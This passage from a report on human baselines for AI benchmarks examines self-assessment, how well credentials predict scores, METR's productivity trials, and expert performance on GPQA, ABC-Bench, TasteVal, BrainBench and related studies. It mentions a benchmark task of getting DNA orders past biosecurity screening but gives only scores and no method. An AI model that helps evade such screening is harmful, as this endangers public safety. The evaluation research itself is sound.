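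Suppose that half the people in a study have enough skill to answer 10 of 20 questions, and the other half enough to answer 14. Luck adds or subtracts two points with equal probability, so a quarter of the people score 8, half score 12 and a quarter score 16. Everyone knows their own skill exactly but not their luck, and everyone adds one point out of optimism when estimating their score.

| Group | Score | Average skill | Average self-estimate | Apparent error |
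|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8 | 10 | 11 | +3 |
| Middle half | 12 | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Highest quarter | 16 | 14 | 15 | −1 |

The lowest scorers seem to overrate themselves by three points and the highest to underrate themselves by one, although everyone has the same insight and the same bias. A second test would show this, because luck on the first test does not carry over. People who scored 8 would average 10 the second time, and people who scored 16 would average 14. Compared with their average scores on the second test, all three groups overrate themselves by one point.

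Kruger and Dunning replied in 2002 with an analysis that allowed for unreliable test scores. Freund and Kasten report that the difference between low and high performers did not completely disappear. This does not settle the dispute, because the correction deals with luck on the test and not with errors in the self-estimates. If nobody had any insight into their own skill and everyone guessed that they were at about the 65th percentile, the lowest quarter would be about 52 points too high and the highest quarter about 22 points too low, even on a perfectly reliable test.

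Both sides can therefore accept that poor performers overestimate themselves, but they disagree about whether poor performers have less insight than everyone else. To test this, researchers have to compare how well people of different skill levels judge their own answers. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jansen and colleagues addressed the statistical objection in 2021 with more than 3,000 people and still found the effect in verbal and logical tests. Low performers struggled to estimate their accuracy, while high performers slightly underestimated theirs. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Dunning and Kruger co-wrote, also attributes the pattern to a lack of insight. The debate has continued, with further papers on the statistical explanation in 2020 and 2024.

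Under either explanation, many of the weakest candidates for rating work will sincerely describe themselves as above average, so asking for above-average skill on a form will not keep them out. The explanations differ on how far to trust a weak rater's confidence in individual answers, which will be a poorer guide if poor performers really have less insight.

### Confidence in a single answer

An overall self-rating reflects both how skilled people are and how modest they are. Two equally good chemists may rate themselves 9 and 6 out of 10 only because one is more modest. People's confidence in each answer (item confidence) also depends on modesty, but modesty affects all of a person's answers in much the same way, so it has little effect when those answers are compared with one another.

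Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same four questions, and each gets the first two right and the last two wrong. Ana is 90% confident in her right answers and 70% confident in her wrong ones. Ben is 60% confident in his right answers and 40% confident in his wrong ones. They are equally skilled, so an overall self-rating that favoured Ana would be misleading. But each of them is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, so each has an AUC of 1.

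The advantage shrinks if an evaluator pools the two sets of answers. The AUC falls to 0.75 because Ben's right answers have lower confidence than Ana's wrong ones. A rule that accepts any answer with at least 65% confidence would accept all four of Ana's, including both mistakes, and none of Ben's.

A simple model makes the reasoning explicit. Write a person's confidence in an answer as

confidence = a + b × evidence,

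where a is the person's general level of confidence, b is how strongly they respond to evidence, and "evidence" is how strongly their knowledge supports the answer. Subtracting the person's average confidence removes a. The result is only as good as the evidence, though. A rater who has learned something false will be confidently wrong on every question that depends on it.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their score on a six-question final test and rated their confidence in their answers. The group without AI underestimated themselves, scoring 0.93 questions higher than they had predicted. They still tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.75.

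That AUC is an average of values calculated within each person's answers, so differences in modesty between people do not affect it. It covers only 82 of the 146 people in the group, because an AUC requires at least one right and one wrong answer. Individual values varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28, as expected with six questions. A test this short can show that people's confidence in each answer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones on average, but it cannot identify whose confidence is reliable.

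### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experienced professionals can be wrong even about work they do every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial mentioned earlier, in which developers forecast their times with and without AI. METR ran the trial with 16 software developers, who worked on 246 real issues in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each issue.

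The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. It actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers were wrong about whether AI would help, but they were much better at predicting which issues would take long. Their forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for those without. As with item confidence, comparisons between tasks were more accurate than a general judgement, though the parallel is loose because these correlations pool all the developers and so also reflect differences between them.

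A lack of feedback may explain the mistake. Each developer did each issue only once, so nobody could compare how long the same work took with and without AI. Some developers also said that AI made the work take less effort, which may have made it feel faster. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

The trial was small and relied mainly on times the developers recorded themselves, although the researchers checked some of these against screen recordings. Becker and colleagues also stress that the slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who know a large codebase very well. The trial is stronger evidence of how badly people can judge an effect on their own work than of how useful AI is in general.

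METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' by 4%, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because more developers had refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. If the 18% is roughly right, the original developers' early 2025 belief about how much AI sped them up is now approximately true, but only because the tools changed.

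Surveys avoid this selection problem but again rely on self-assessment. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median answers were that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. That trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Both results could be right, since the groups and measures differ, but the trial is a reason to doubt the recollection.

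METR reviewed the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the trial, or they may have overcorrected and understated their gains. Most answers to different questions were broadly consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

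Productivity can also be estimated from recorded output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate doesn't depend on how productive people feel, but it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

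### Self-assessment with AI assistance

People who work with AI also have to judge a result that is only partly their own. Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test using ChatGPT. On average, they scored 13.0, about three points higher than people who worked without AI in an earlier study, but estimated their score at 16.5. They had guessed beforehand that the AI alone would get about 16.5 right, so they may have been rating the AI rather than themselves.

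AI users overestimated their performance even when researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version of the research, which covers two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom used AI.

Fernandes and colleagues also found that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI, although their raw averages suggest otherwise. The lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. As in the example with three groups, such a gap can appear even when the groups judge their own performance equally well. The researchers based their conclusion on a statistical model that separates this kind of gap from real differences in how well people judge themselves.

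*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why AI makes it harder for people to judge their own skill. Without AI, people can learn something about their skill by looking at their work, because a novice's essay usually reads like one. A novice using AI can produce an essay that looks like an expert's, so the essay no longer shows how skilled its writer is. An organisation that hires raters based on written answers they prepared at home has the same problem.

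Evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes people worse at judging themselves. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes small to moderate declines in self-assessment accuracy among people who routinely hand work to AI. *Designing Against Deskilling*, however, found no significant difference between its groups. People who had AI but no other help underestimated their final test score by 0.53 questions, and their confidence ratings on individual questions had an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for those without AI.

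In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

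## Do degrees and experience predict scores on benchmark tasks?

Baseliners' scores on benchmark tasks are direct evidence of how well credentials predict performance. They show that specialists can outscore non-specialists by a wide margin. There is much less evidence on whether credentials predict which qualified people will score higher, but qualified people's scores vary so much that a minimum qualification clearly guarantees very little.

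### Specialists and outsiders

The best-known comparison comes from GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists, who had or were studying for a PhD in the question's field, answered 65% correctly. Non-specialists answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and averaged more than half an hour per question. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If everyone either knew an answer or guessed at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-specialists about 12%.

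The outsiders also had PhD-level training, but in other fields, so GPQA is poor evidence on whether a PhD helps in general. It is better evidence that scores depend on how closely a person's specialty matches the question. The gap is large partly because Rein and colleagues paid question writers bonuses for questions that specialists could answer and outsiders could not. Questions from everyday laboratory work might separate the two groups less.

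Experts can score low even on questions in their own specialty. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own subfields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists. A test-taker has to pick out every true statement in a question and no false ones, so 22.1% does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about virology. It is also a group average, so we cannot tell from it whether a virologist with twenty years in the laboratory does better than one with five.

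A related test covers human pathogens more broadly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that a score of 31% is higher than the median expert biologist's. All the models in the report scored between 48.3% and 61%. However, the biologists answered only questions that matched their own expertise, while the models' scores were for the full test.

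Matching questions to people in this way produces a baseline that no individual could reach alone. Suppose a chemist took a test like GPQA with equal numbers of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. At GPQA's average rates for specialists and outsiders, the chemist would score

(1/3 × 65%) + (2/3 × 34%) ≈ 44%.

A model that scores 50% would beat this chemist but not a team of specialists who each answered the questions in their own field. The chemist's score is the more relevant comparison when an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives a lone attacker knowledge from outside their field. The team's score is more relevant to whether the model can replace a specialist's advice.

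### How much do qualified people differ?

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, required each baseliner to have a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Baseliners also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of programming in Python, and the researchers checked their CVs. The benchmark's three tasks are designing DNA fragments that assemble into a longer sequence, getting DNA orders past safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Baseliners had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

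| Task | Baseliners | Mean score (maximum 1) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Evading screening | 13 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Programming a robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The averages don't show how much individual scores varied. Liu and colleagues do not list those scores, but they give each model's rank among the baseliners, and most of the scores on the fragment task can be worked out from that. A model that scored 0.75 ranked above seven of the 12 people, one that scored 0.76 ranked above 11, and one with a perfect score also ranked above only 11. Four people must therefore have scored about 0.75, and one must have had a perfect score. Those five scores add up to about 4.0, which is already the total for the whole group (12 × 0.33), so the other seven people must have scored close to zero. Scores like these would give a standard error of 0.12,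 the published figure.

By the same reasoning, seven of the 13 people averaged at most about 0.04 on the screening task. On both tasks, more than half of a group with doctorates or equivalent experience achieved almost nothing, while others did well. An organisation that hired one person who met these requirements could have ended up with either a strong or a weak performer.

Some baseliners with the right specialty probably failed because the format of the task didn't suit them. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated design tool, not by writing a Python script. Several baseliners made programming mistakes despite their two years of experience. The researchers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring, but not errors in a program's logic.

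Effort may also have varied. Each baseliner received $200 per completed task if they made a reasonable effort, so better answers did not earn more. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have raised scores, for instance by prompting people to spend less time on background research and more on checking their work. They attribute the variation in scores to differences in motivation, biological skill and coding ability, and note that the field has no agreed definition of an expert.

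Matching questions to experts' fields is hard, even when researchers try to do it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in 33 areas of physics, chemistry and biology. About 74% of the experts had doctorates, 18% had master's degrees and 8% had bachelor's degrees. The researchers say they matched questions to each expert's area of active research.

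Their own table of specialties suggests a looser match. It lists zoology among the baseliners' fields for both quantum physics and particle physics, and software engineering among those for immunology. Some of these people may have had a second specialty that the table leaves out. But the group was also small for so many areas. The published percentages all fit a total of 39 people, which would mean seven physicists covered nine areas of physics.

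The experts predicted about 20% of results correctly, while the models scored between 14% and 26%. Someone who guessed on every multiple-choice question and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, because 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. Experts scored 26% in physics and 23% in biology, but only 9% in chemistry. Chemistry was generally the hardest subject for the models too, so the experts' low score there may reflect harder questions, less skilled experts or both.

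These experts were much better at recognising which results they could predict. For each question, they rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. Because their overall accuracy was only 20%, they can have given the highest rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. For an evaluator who needs reliable answers, such a rating is far more useful than knowing that someone has a doctorate.

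### What if only the best expert counts?

When qualified people's scores differ this much, whether a model beats humans can depend on whose score is used. The table applies three possible baselines to the DNA fragment task, on which Liu and colleagues tested eight models.

| Human baseline | Score | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | about 0 | 8 |
| Average of all 12 people | 0.33 | 8 |
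| Best person | 1.00 | 0 (one tied) |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best person. The benchmark measures one part of "research taste", the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A person or model proposes experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and an AI coding agent runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

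Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field and writing a short review of it. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the comparison uses eight of the 24 attempts.

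Using the best attempt as the baseline makes it harder to beat, and more so the more people try. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, the best of three 0.85, and the best of five 1.16. Recruiting more people therefore raises the baseline even if they are no more skilled than the first ones. The best attempt probably also benefited from luck, which may not repeat.

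Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the models' six attempts at each task instead of taking the best, which makes the comparison strict on the models. Even so, the best experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's advantage over the average expert would be larger.

Taking the best attempt is appropriate for a claim that AI can outperform a leading researcher. It also protects against baseliners who didn't try very hard, as some in *ABC-Bench* may not have. But it would be a poor way to estimate what a typical member of the profession can do, and it doesn't show which credentials the best performers had. Jaffe and Sherburn report that people's performance varied widely but do not relate the differences to experience or employer.

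The experts had research experience but still needed time to get used to the test's unusual way of working. An automated monitor rejected experiment proposals that were too vague for the coding agent to carry out or that specified too much about the code. It rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per attempt in the human attempts that set the baseline, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. About three-quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for vagueness. Across all the human attempts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so they may not have hurt the experts much. But the improvement shows that a test can be unfamiliar even to people who know its subject well, and an evaluator could give baseliners practice before measuring them.

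### Do self-rated experts score higher?

BrainBench provides more direct evidence on differences between specialists. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave neuroscientists two versions of a recent paper's abstract, the original and one with altered results. Participants chose the version they thought was real, then rated their confidence and their expertise on that question. Of 202 participants, 171 passed the study's checks on expertise and engagement.

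The neuroscientists in Luo and colleagues' study chose correctly 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for each question, accuracy rose to 66.2%. Each question had about five human answers, so this is roughly the same as using the answer from whoever claimed to know the most about the topic.

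The gain is small and uncertain. If the top fifth of answers were 66.2% correct, the rest were about 62.7% correct. With 1,011 answers, the 95% confidence interval for this 3.5-point gap runs from about −4 to 11 points, treating the answers as independent even though most people gave several. Knowing only whether an answer came from the top fifth gives an AUC of about 0.51 for telling right answers from wrong ones, barely better than guessing. Using the full range of ratings might work somewhat better.

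The supplement to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that self-rated expertise generally correlated positively with accuracy, but not strongly or uniformly. It suggests this is partly because people use the scale differently and expertise involves more than predicting results. Many participants also seem to have rated themselves modestly, since even the top fifth of ratings started at only around 50 out of 100.

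People's confidence in each answer also predicted whether it was right, and this relationship was statistically clear. The published equation for the experts is

log-odds of a correct answer ≈ 0.02 + 0.01 × confidence.

Assuming confidence was rated from 0 to 100, as expertise was, the published coefficient implies that accuracy rises from about 50% at no confidence to about 73% at full confidence. The 73% is rough because the coefficient is given to only two decimal places. As with the feasibility ratings for predicted experiments, people seem to have known something useful about individual questions that a broader measure of expertise doesn't capture.

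Participants ranged from students who had not yet started a doctorate to professors. Doctoral students gave 300 of the answers and academic staff gave 256. With groups of this size, a difference in accuracy has to reach about eight points to be statistically significant, so the study could detect a large advantage for professors but could easily miss a modest one.

BrainBench is even less suited to identifying the best individuals, because each participant answered only about six of the main questions. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* notes that each also judged three from a separate, AI-written set. At 63.4% accuracy, luck alone would make scores on six questions vary with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

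Suppose that neuroscientists' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of five points. The reliability of a six-question score is then

5² / (5² + 20²) ≈ 0.06.

A credential whose true correlation with skill was 0.5 would correlate at only about 0.12 with these scores. Even if each participant answered all 200 main questions, reliability would reach only about 0.68. Benchmarks often have many people answer a few questions each. This estimates a group's average efficiently but leaves too little data on each person to show which credentials matter, so finding no clear relationship in such data is weak evidence that none exists.

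### Speed, success and METR's time horizons

For METR's time horizons, baseliners' speed matters as well as their success. METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

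If every baseliner took twice as long, every model's time horizon would double, even though the models had not changed. The rate of progress would look the same, because old and new models' horizons would grow by the same factor. The trend changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. If an old model had a horizon of ten minutes and a new one four hours, the increase would be 24-fold. But if baseliners took the right amount of time on short tasks and twice as long as they should on long ones, the new model's horizon would appear to be eight hours, and the increase 48-fold.

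A poor match seems most likely on long tasks, because they tend to involve more tools and more specialised knowledge. The large gap described earlier between METR's contractors and maintainers came from unfamiliar code and tools. METR designs its main tasks to need little background knowledge, which should reduce this problem.

Failures complicate the effect of skill. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, using a geometric mean, which is the average suited to ratios. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in two hours and eight hours, and the others give up but would each have needed 16 hours. The successful attempts give

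√(2 × 8) = 4 hours,

while all four people would have averaged eight hours. More persistent baseliners would therefore have made this task look longer, and faster ones would have made it look shorter. Replacing the baseliners with better-qualified people could move the time horizon in either direction, depending on whether they mainly worked faster or mainly solved tasks that others had abandoned.

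How people are paid can also bias estimates of task length in either direction. People paid by the hour have little reason to hurry, so tasks may look longer than they are. People paid only for a correct solution have a reason to abandon a hard task early, which removes slow attempts from the average and makes the task look shorter. A bonus for finishing quickly reduces the first problem but could make the second worse. Evaluators can check for both by reporting how many people gave up and after how long.

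### Reporting human baselines

Readers can judge a human baseline only if the evaluator explains who set it and under what conditions. Wei and colleagues (2025), cited in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that reports may claim a model scores above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were. In the results for DNA fragments, the median person scored about zero and one person scored perfectly, so "better than experts" could mean better than either of them.

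The STREAM standard asks developers to report the size and qualifications of the human baseline group, statistics on its performance, any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and how they got people to perform at their best. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and to offer another point of comparison.

Liu and colleagues meet much of this standard. They report qualifications, pay, time limits and standard errors, and they explain that requiring code may have lowered people's scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also discloses that experts and models did not answer the same set of pathogen questions, a difference that developers should describe under this standard.

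STREAM's summary checklist has no item for scores broken down by credentials, which are needed to find out whether credentials predict performance. An evaluator could publish an anonymous table with each baseliner's degree, field, years of experience and self-rating next to their score on each task. For a small group, exact details might identify people, so broad categories would be safer. Twelve people are too few to support a conclusion about any credential, but other researchers could combine such tables from many benchmarks, as long as they compared people who had attempted the same tasks.

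## Who is good at judging text, claims and forecasts that can be checked?

Raters and annotators mostly judge work they didn't produce. Researchers can measure this skill when they know who wrote a text, whether a claim was true or how an event turned out. The best predictors of accuracy in these studies are practice at the task itself and past accuracy. Education, seniority and familiarity with the topic have predicted little, although some of the studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

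### Recognising AI-written text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked freelancers whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles, split into five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from publications such as the New York Times, and the other half were AI-written articles with the same titles and similar lengths. The freelancers had no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

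The researchers began with five annotators of varied backgrounds. Four of them labelled about 52% of the first batch correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, got 58 of 60 right.

To find more people like this, the researchers recruited ten writers and editors who often used language models and had edited text the models produced. Each recruit first judged five articles that most of the original annotators had got wrong. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to judge the full batch of 60, where four of them reached the required score of 54. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts" who judged the other four batches. The table shows how many of the 60 articles in each batch they labelled correctly, calculated from the published error rates.

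| Expert | GPT-4o (used for selection) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| 2 | 59 | 45 | 53 | 54 | 53 |
| 3 | 54 | 60 | 58 | 35 | 29 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Majority vote | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 | 60 |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. It was right about every article in the last batch, for which the researchers had told o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to avoid the giveaways the experts had listed.

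The researchers chose the experts for their scores on the first batch, so those scores probably overstate their skill. On the other four batches, which are a fairer test, the experts averaged 90%, compared with 95% on the first, so luck on the first batch explains little of their success.

The selection matters more for conclusions about frequent users in general. Six of the ten recruits had the right background but did not become experts. Some of them may still have been good at the task, because a person who could label 80% of such articles correctly would fail the short screen about a quarter of the time. The study is therefore strong evidence that some people who often write with AI can recognise its output very accurately, but much weaker evidence that most can.

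General writing credentials did not help the four annotators who performed at chance. One was a writer with a doctorate or professional degree, another tutored English and wrote advertising copy, and a third did transcription and editing. The fourth used language models daily, but not for writing. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion. The study also had no group of frequent AI users without writing or language jobs, so practice with AI text may help most among people who already read closely for a living.

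The experts' practice probably worked because people who edit AI text see many examples whose source they know, which is almost as good as getting feedback. The experts had learned which words and phrases AI overuses, while the weaker annotators treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The weaker annotators were nearly as confident, rating their confidence at an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts on the same batch.

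Expert 3's results show how quickly skill at recognising AI text can go out of date. This person labelled every article in the Claude batch correctly but then recognised only 5 of 30 articles by o1-Pro and none of the 30 disguised ones. Russell and colleagues explain that the expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and that o1-Pro used both. All the models in the study date from 2024, so even the other four experts would need a new test before anyone relied on them to recognise text from current models.

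### Background and experience in crowd fact-checking

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) studied whether ordinary internet users can judge political claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated. In one experiment, 600 American crowd workers used a search engine to check statements by US and Australian politicians. Soprano measured how well each worker separated true statements from false ones and compared this with the worker's answers to a background questionnaire.

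Accuracy had a correlation of 0.15 with scores on a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and 0.13 with age. A correlation of 0.15 implies that, in a random pair of workers, the one with the higher reflection score would be the better judge about 55% of the time. Education and income had no significant relationship with accuracy. With 600 people, a correlation of about 0.08 would have been significant, so any correlation in the data was smaller than that.

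A second experiment used 60 statements about COVID-19, which workers rated on the six-level scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Individual workers did poorly, choosing the exact level 13% to 21% of the time depending on their political views, compared with 17% for random guessing. Very conservative workers did slightly worse than some other groups. Nothing else in the questionnaire was clearly related to quality, and this time the reflection test wasn't either. Each worker judged only six statements, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect.

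Soprano also tried giving more weight to workers whose political views or reflection scores suggested they would be accurate, but this did not significantly improve the crowd's agreement with the fact-checkers. The weights ranged only from 0.5 to 1, so no worker counted more than twice as much as another, and the weighting could hardly have changed much.

Experience with the task was more useful. Soprano ran the COVID-19 task four times between May and August 2020, each time with new workers, and also invited earlier workers back. Soprano concludes that workers' experience influenced the quality of their judgements and that quality improved over time. Part of the improvement may be due to who chose to return, since only 29 of the first 100 workers came back in June and they may have been more conscientious. Workers also sped up within a session, from about 300 seconds on the first statement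 to 180 on the eighth, with no clear loss of quality.

### Judging a forecast by its explanation

Raters often have to decide whether to trust a conclusion by reading the argument for it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested how well people do this, using a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for future events and could add a written rationale. In the last season, other forecasters used a checklist of good forecasting practice to rate how useful these rationales were, from 1 to 5. These raters had already forecast the same questions but could not see the probability attached to each rationale.

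Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. When two rationales had different ratings, the higher-rated one came with the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time. Ratings correlated much more strongly with length, measured as the square root of the word count (0.62). Length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast (−0.03).

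The raters were right to prefer rationales with concrete facts and to mark down vague ones. But they barely penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast once other features were taken into account. GPT-4o scored the same rationales for dozens of reasoning patterns, and a statistical model weighted those scores using data from earlier seasons. The weighted scores had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, so the rationales contained information that the human raters missed or gave too little weight. The checklist may have contributed to the problem, because a writer needs more words to cover more of its items.

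Ratings of rationales were much better at identifying good forecasters than good forecasts. Among 141 people with at least ten rated rationales each, average rating correlated at 0.40 with overall accuracy. The difference arises mainly because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was.

Suppose that a series of unrelated events each have a 40% chance of happening. A good forecaster says 40% every time and a poor one says 60%. Tournaments usually score forecasts with the Brier score,

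(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the event happens, the good forecaster scores 0.36 and the poor one 0.16. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed. The poor forecaster therefore wins on 40% of individual questions, but has only about a 2% chance of being ahead after 100 questions. Averaging removes most of the luck, so any real sign of skill has a stronger correlation with a person's record than with one result. It also smooths out the ratings, on which individual raters often disagreed.

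A forecaster's accuracy in one season likewise had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy over the next season, but only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. The 0.70 is probably somewhat inflated, because the season score also depended on how many questions people answered. The figure of 0.07 for human ratings is thus poor, but even an excellent predictor would look weak when judged on single forecasts.

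People who wrote longer rationales were somewhat better forecasters overall, with a correlation of 0.24. Preferring longer rationales may therefore help a rater pick out diligent people, even though it does not help in choosing between individual forecasts.

Raters did better on single forecasts in a second dataset, from a study with different questions and forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues report that ratings of how helpful a rationale was correlated at 0.19 with the forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.16 for the automated score. For forecasters' overall accuracy, the correlations were 0.33 for the ratings and 0.46 for the automated score. The raters may have done better in this dataset because they judged how much a rationale helped them update their own forecast, not how well it followed a checklist. The increase from 0.07 in the first dataset to 0.19 in the second suggests that an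 evaluator should test the rating question as well as the raters.

### Senior and junior judges of research ideas

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, compared senior and junior researchers on the same task. They used an AI to summarise the idea behind each of 120 recent management articles, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. Participants sorted the ideas into four tiers of quality. An answer counted as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that published the article. Each tier had 30 articles, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

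The 48 experts were journal editors and editorial board members. The 174 juniors were mainly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

| | Experts | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote, without ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Average number of votes per idea | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.06 | 0.10 |

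The two majority votes look equally accurate, but the juniors had over six times as many votes per idea. When the researchers simulated junior panels of the same size as the expert ones, the juniors' accuracy fell to 36.1%. Seniority may therefore add about five percentage points of accuracy for both individuals and panels. The evidence is weak. If every rating is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between individuals runs from about −1 to 10 points. The researchers also excluded juniors who spent less than a minute per idea but did not apply this rule to the experts, so the juniors in the table are a more careful group than the full set of volunteers.

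The experts' familiarity with a topic had almost no correlation with whether they were right (0.01). Their confidence did not clearly predict accuracy either (0.06). The juniors' confidence predicted it slightly (0.10), but the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. These correlations pool everyone's ratings, so they may understate how well each person could tell which of their own answers were right.

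Gong and colleagues also found that career stage did not predict accuracy among the experts, but this is weak evidence because each expert judged only about eight ideas. At 36% accuracy, luck alone would make individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. One expert got every idea right. If that person judged eight ideas, an average expert would have had about a 1 in 3,400 chance of doing the same, which suggests that this expert was unusually skilled or perhaps recognised some of the articles.

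The answer key is another reason for caution, because journals accept articles partly for their data, methods and writing, which participants could not see. An expert who correctly recognised a good idea would be marked wrong if poor data had kept the article out of a leading journal. Participants also got no credit for near misses. The experts agreed moderately on which ideas were better than others (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31), but hardly at all on the exact tier (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05).

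The summaries contained more information about the journal than people used. A small language model trained on thousands of earlier examples chose the right tier 59% of the time. It may have learned which topics and theories leading journals tend to publish rather than how to recognise a good idea. It had also seen the correct tier for every training example, while an editor seldom learns where a rejected article ends up or whether rejecting it was a mistake.

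### Judging with AI tools

Many annotators now work with AI, which may change who is most accurate. Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, had three financial analysts answer questions about large banks from the banks' public documents. An earlier research team had agreed on the answers. After taking a quiz on the subject and on AI, the analysts answered some questions by hand and others with an AI tool that searched the documents. With the tool, they could ask follow-up questions and check the documents themselves.

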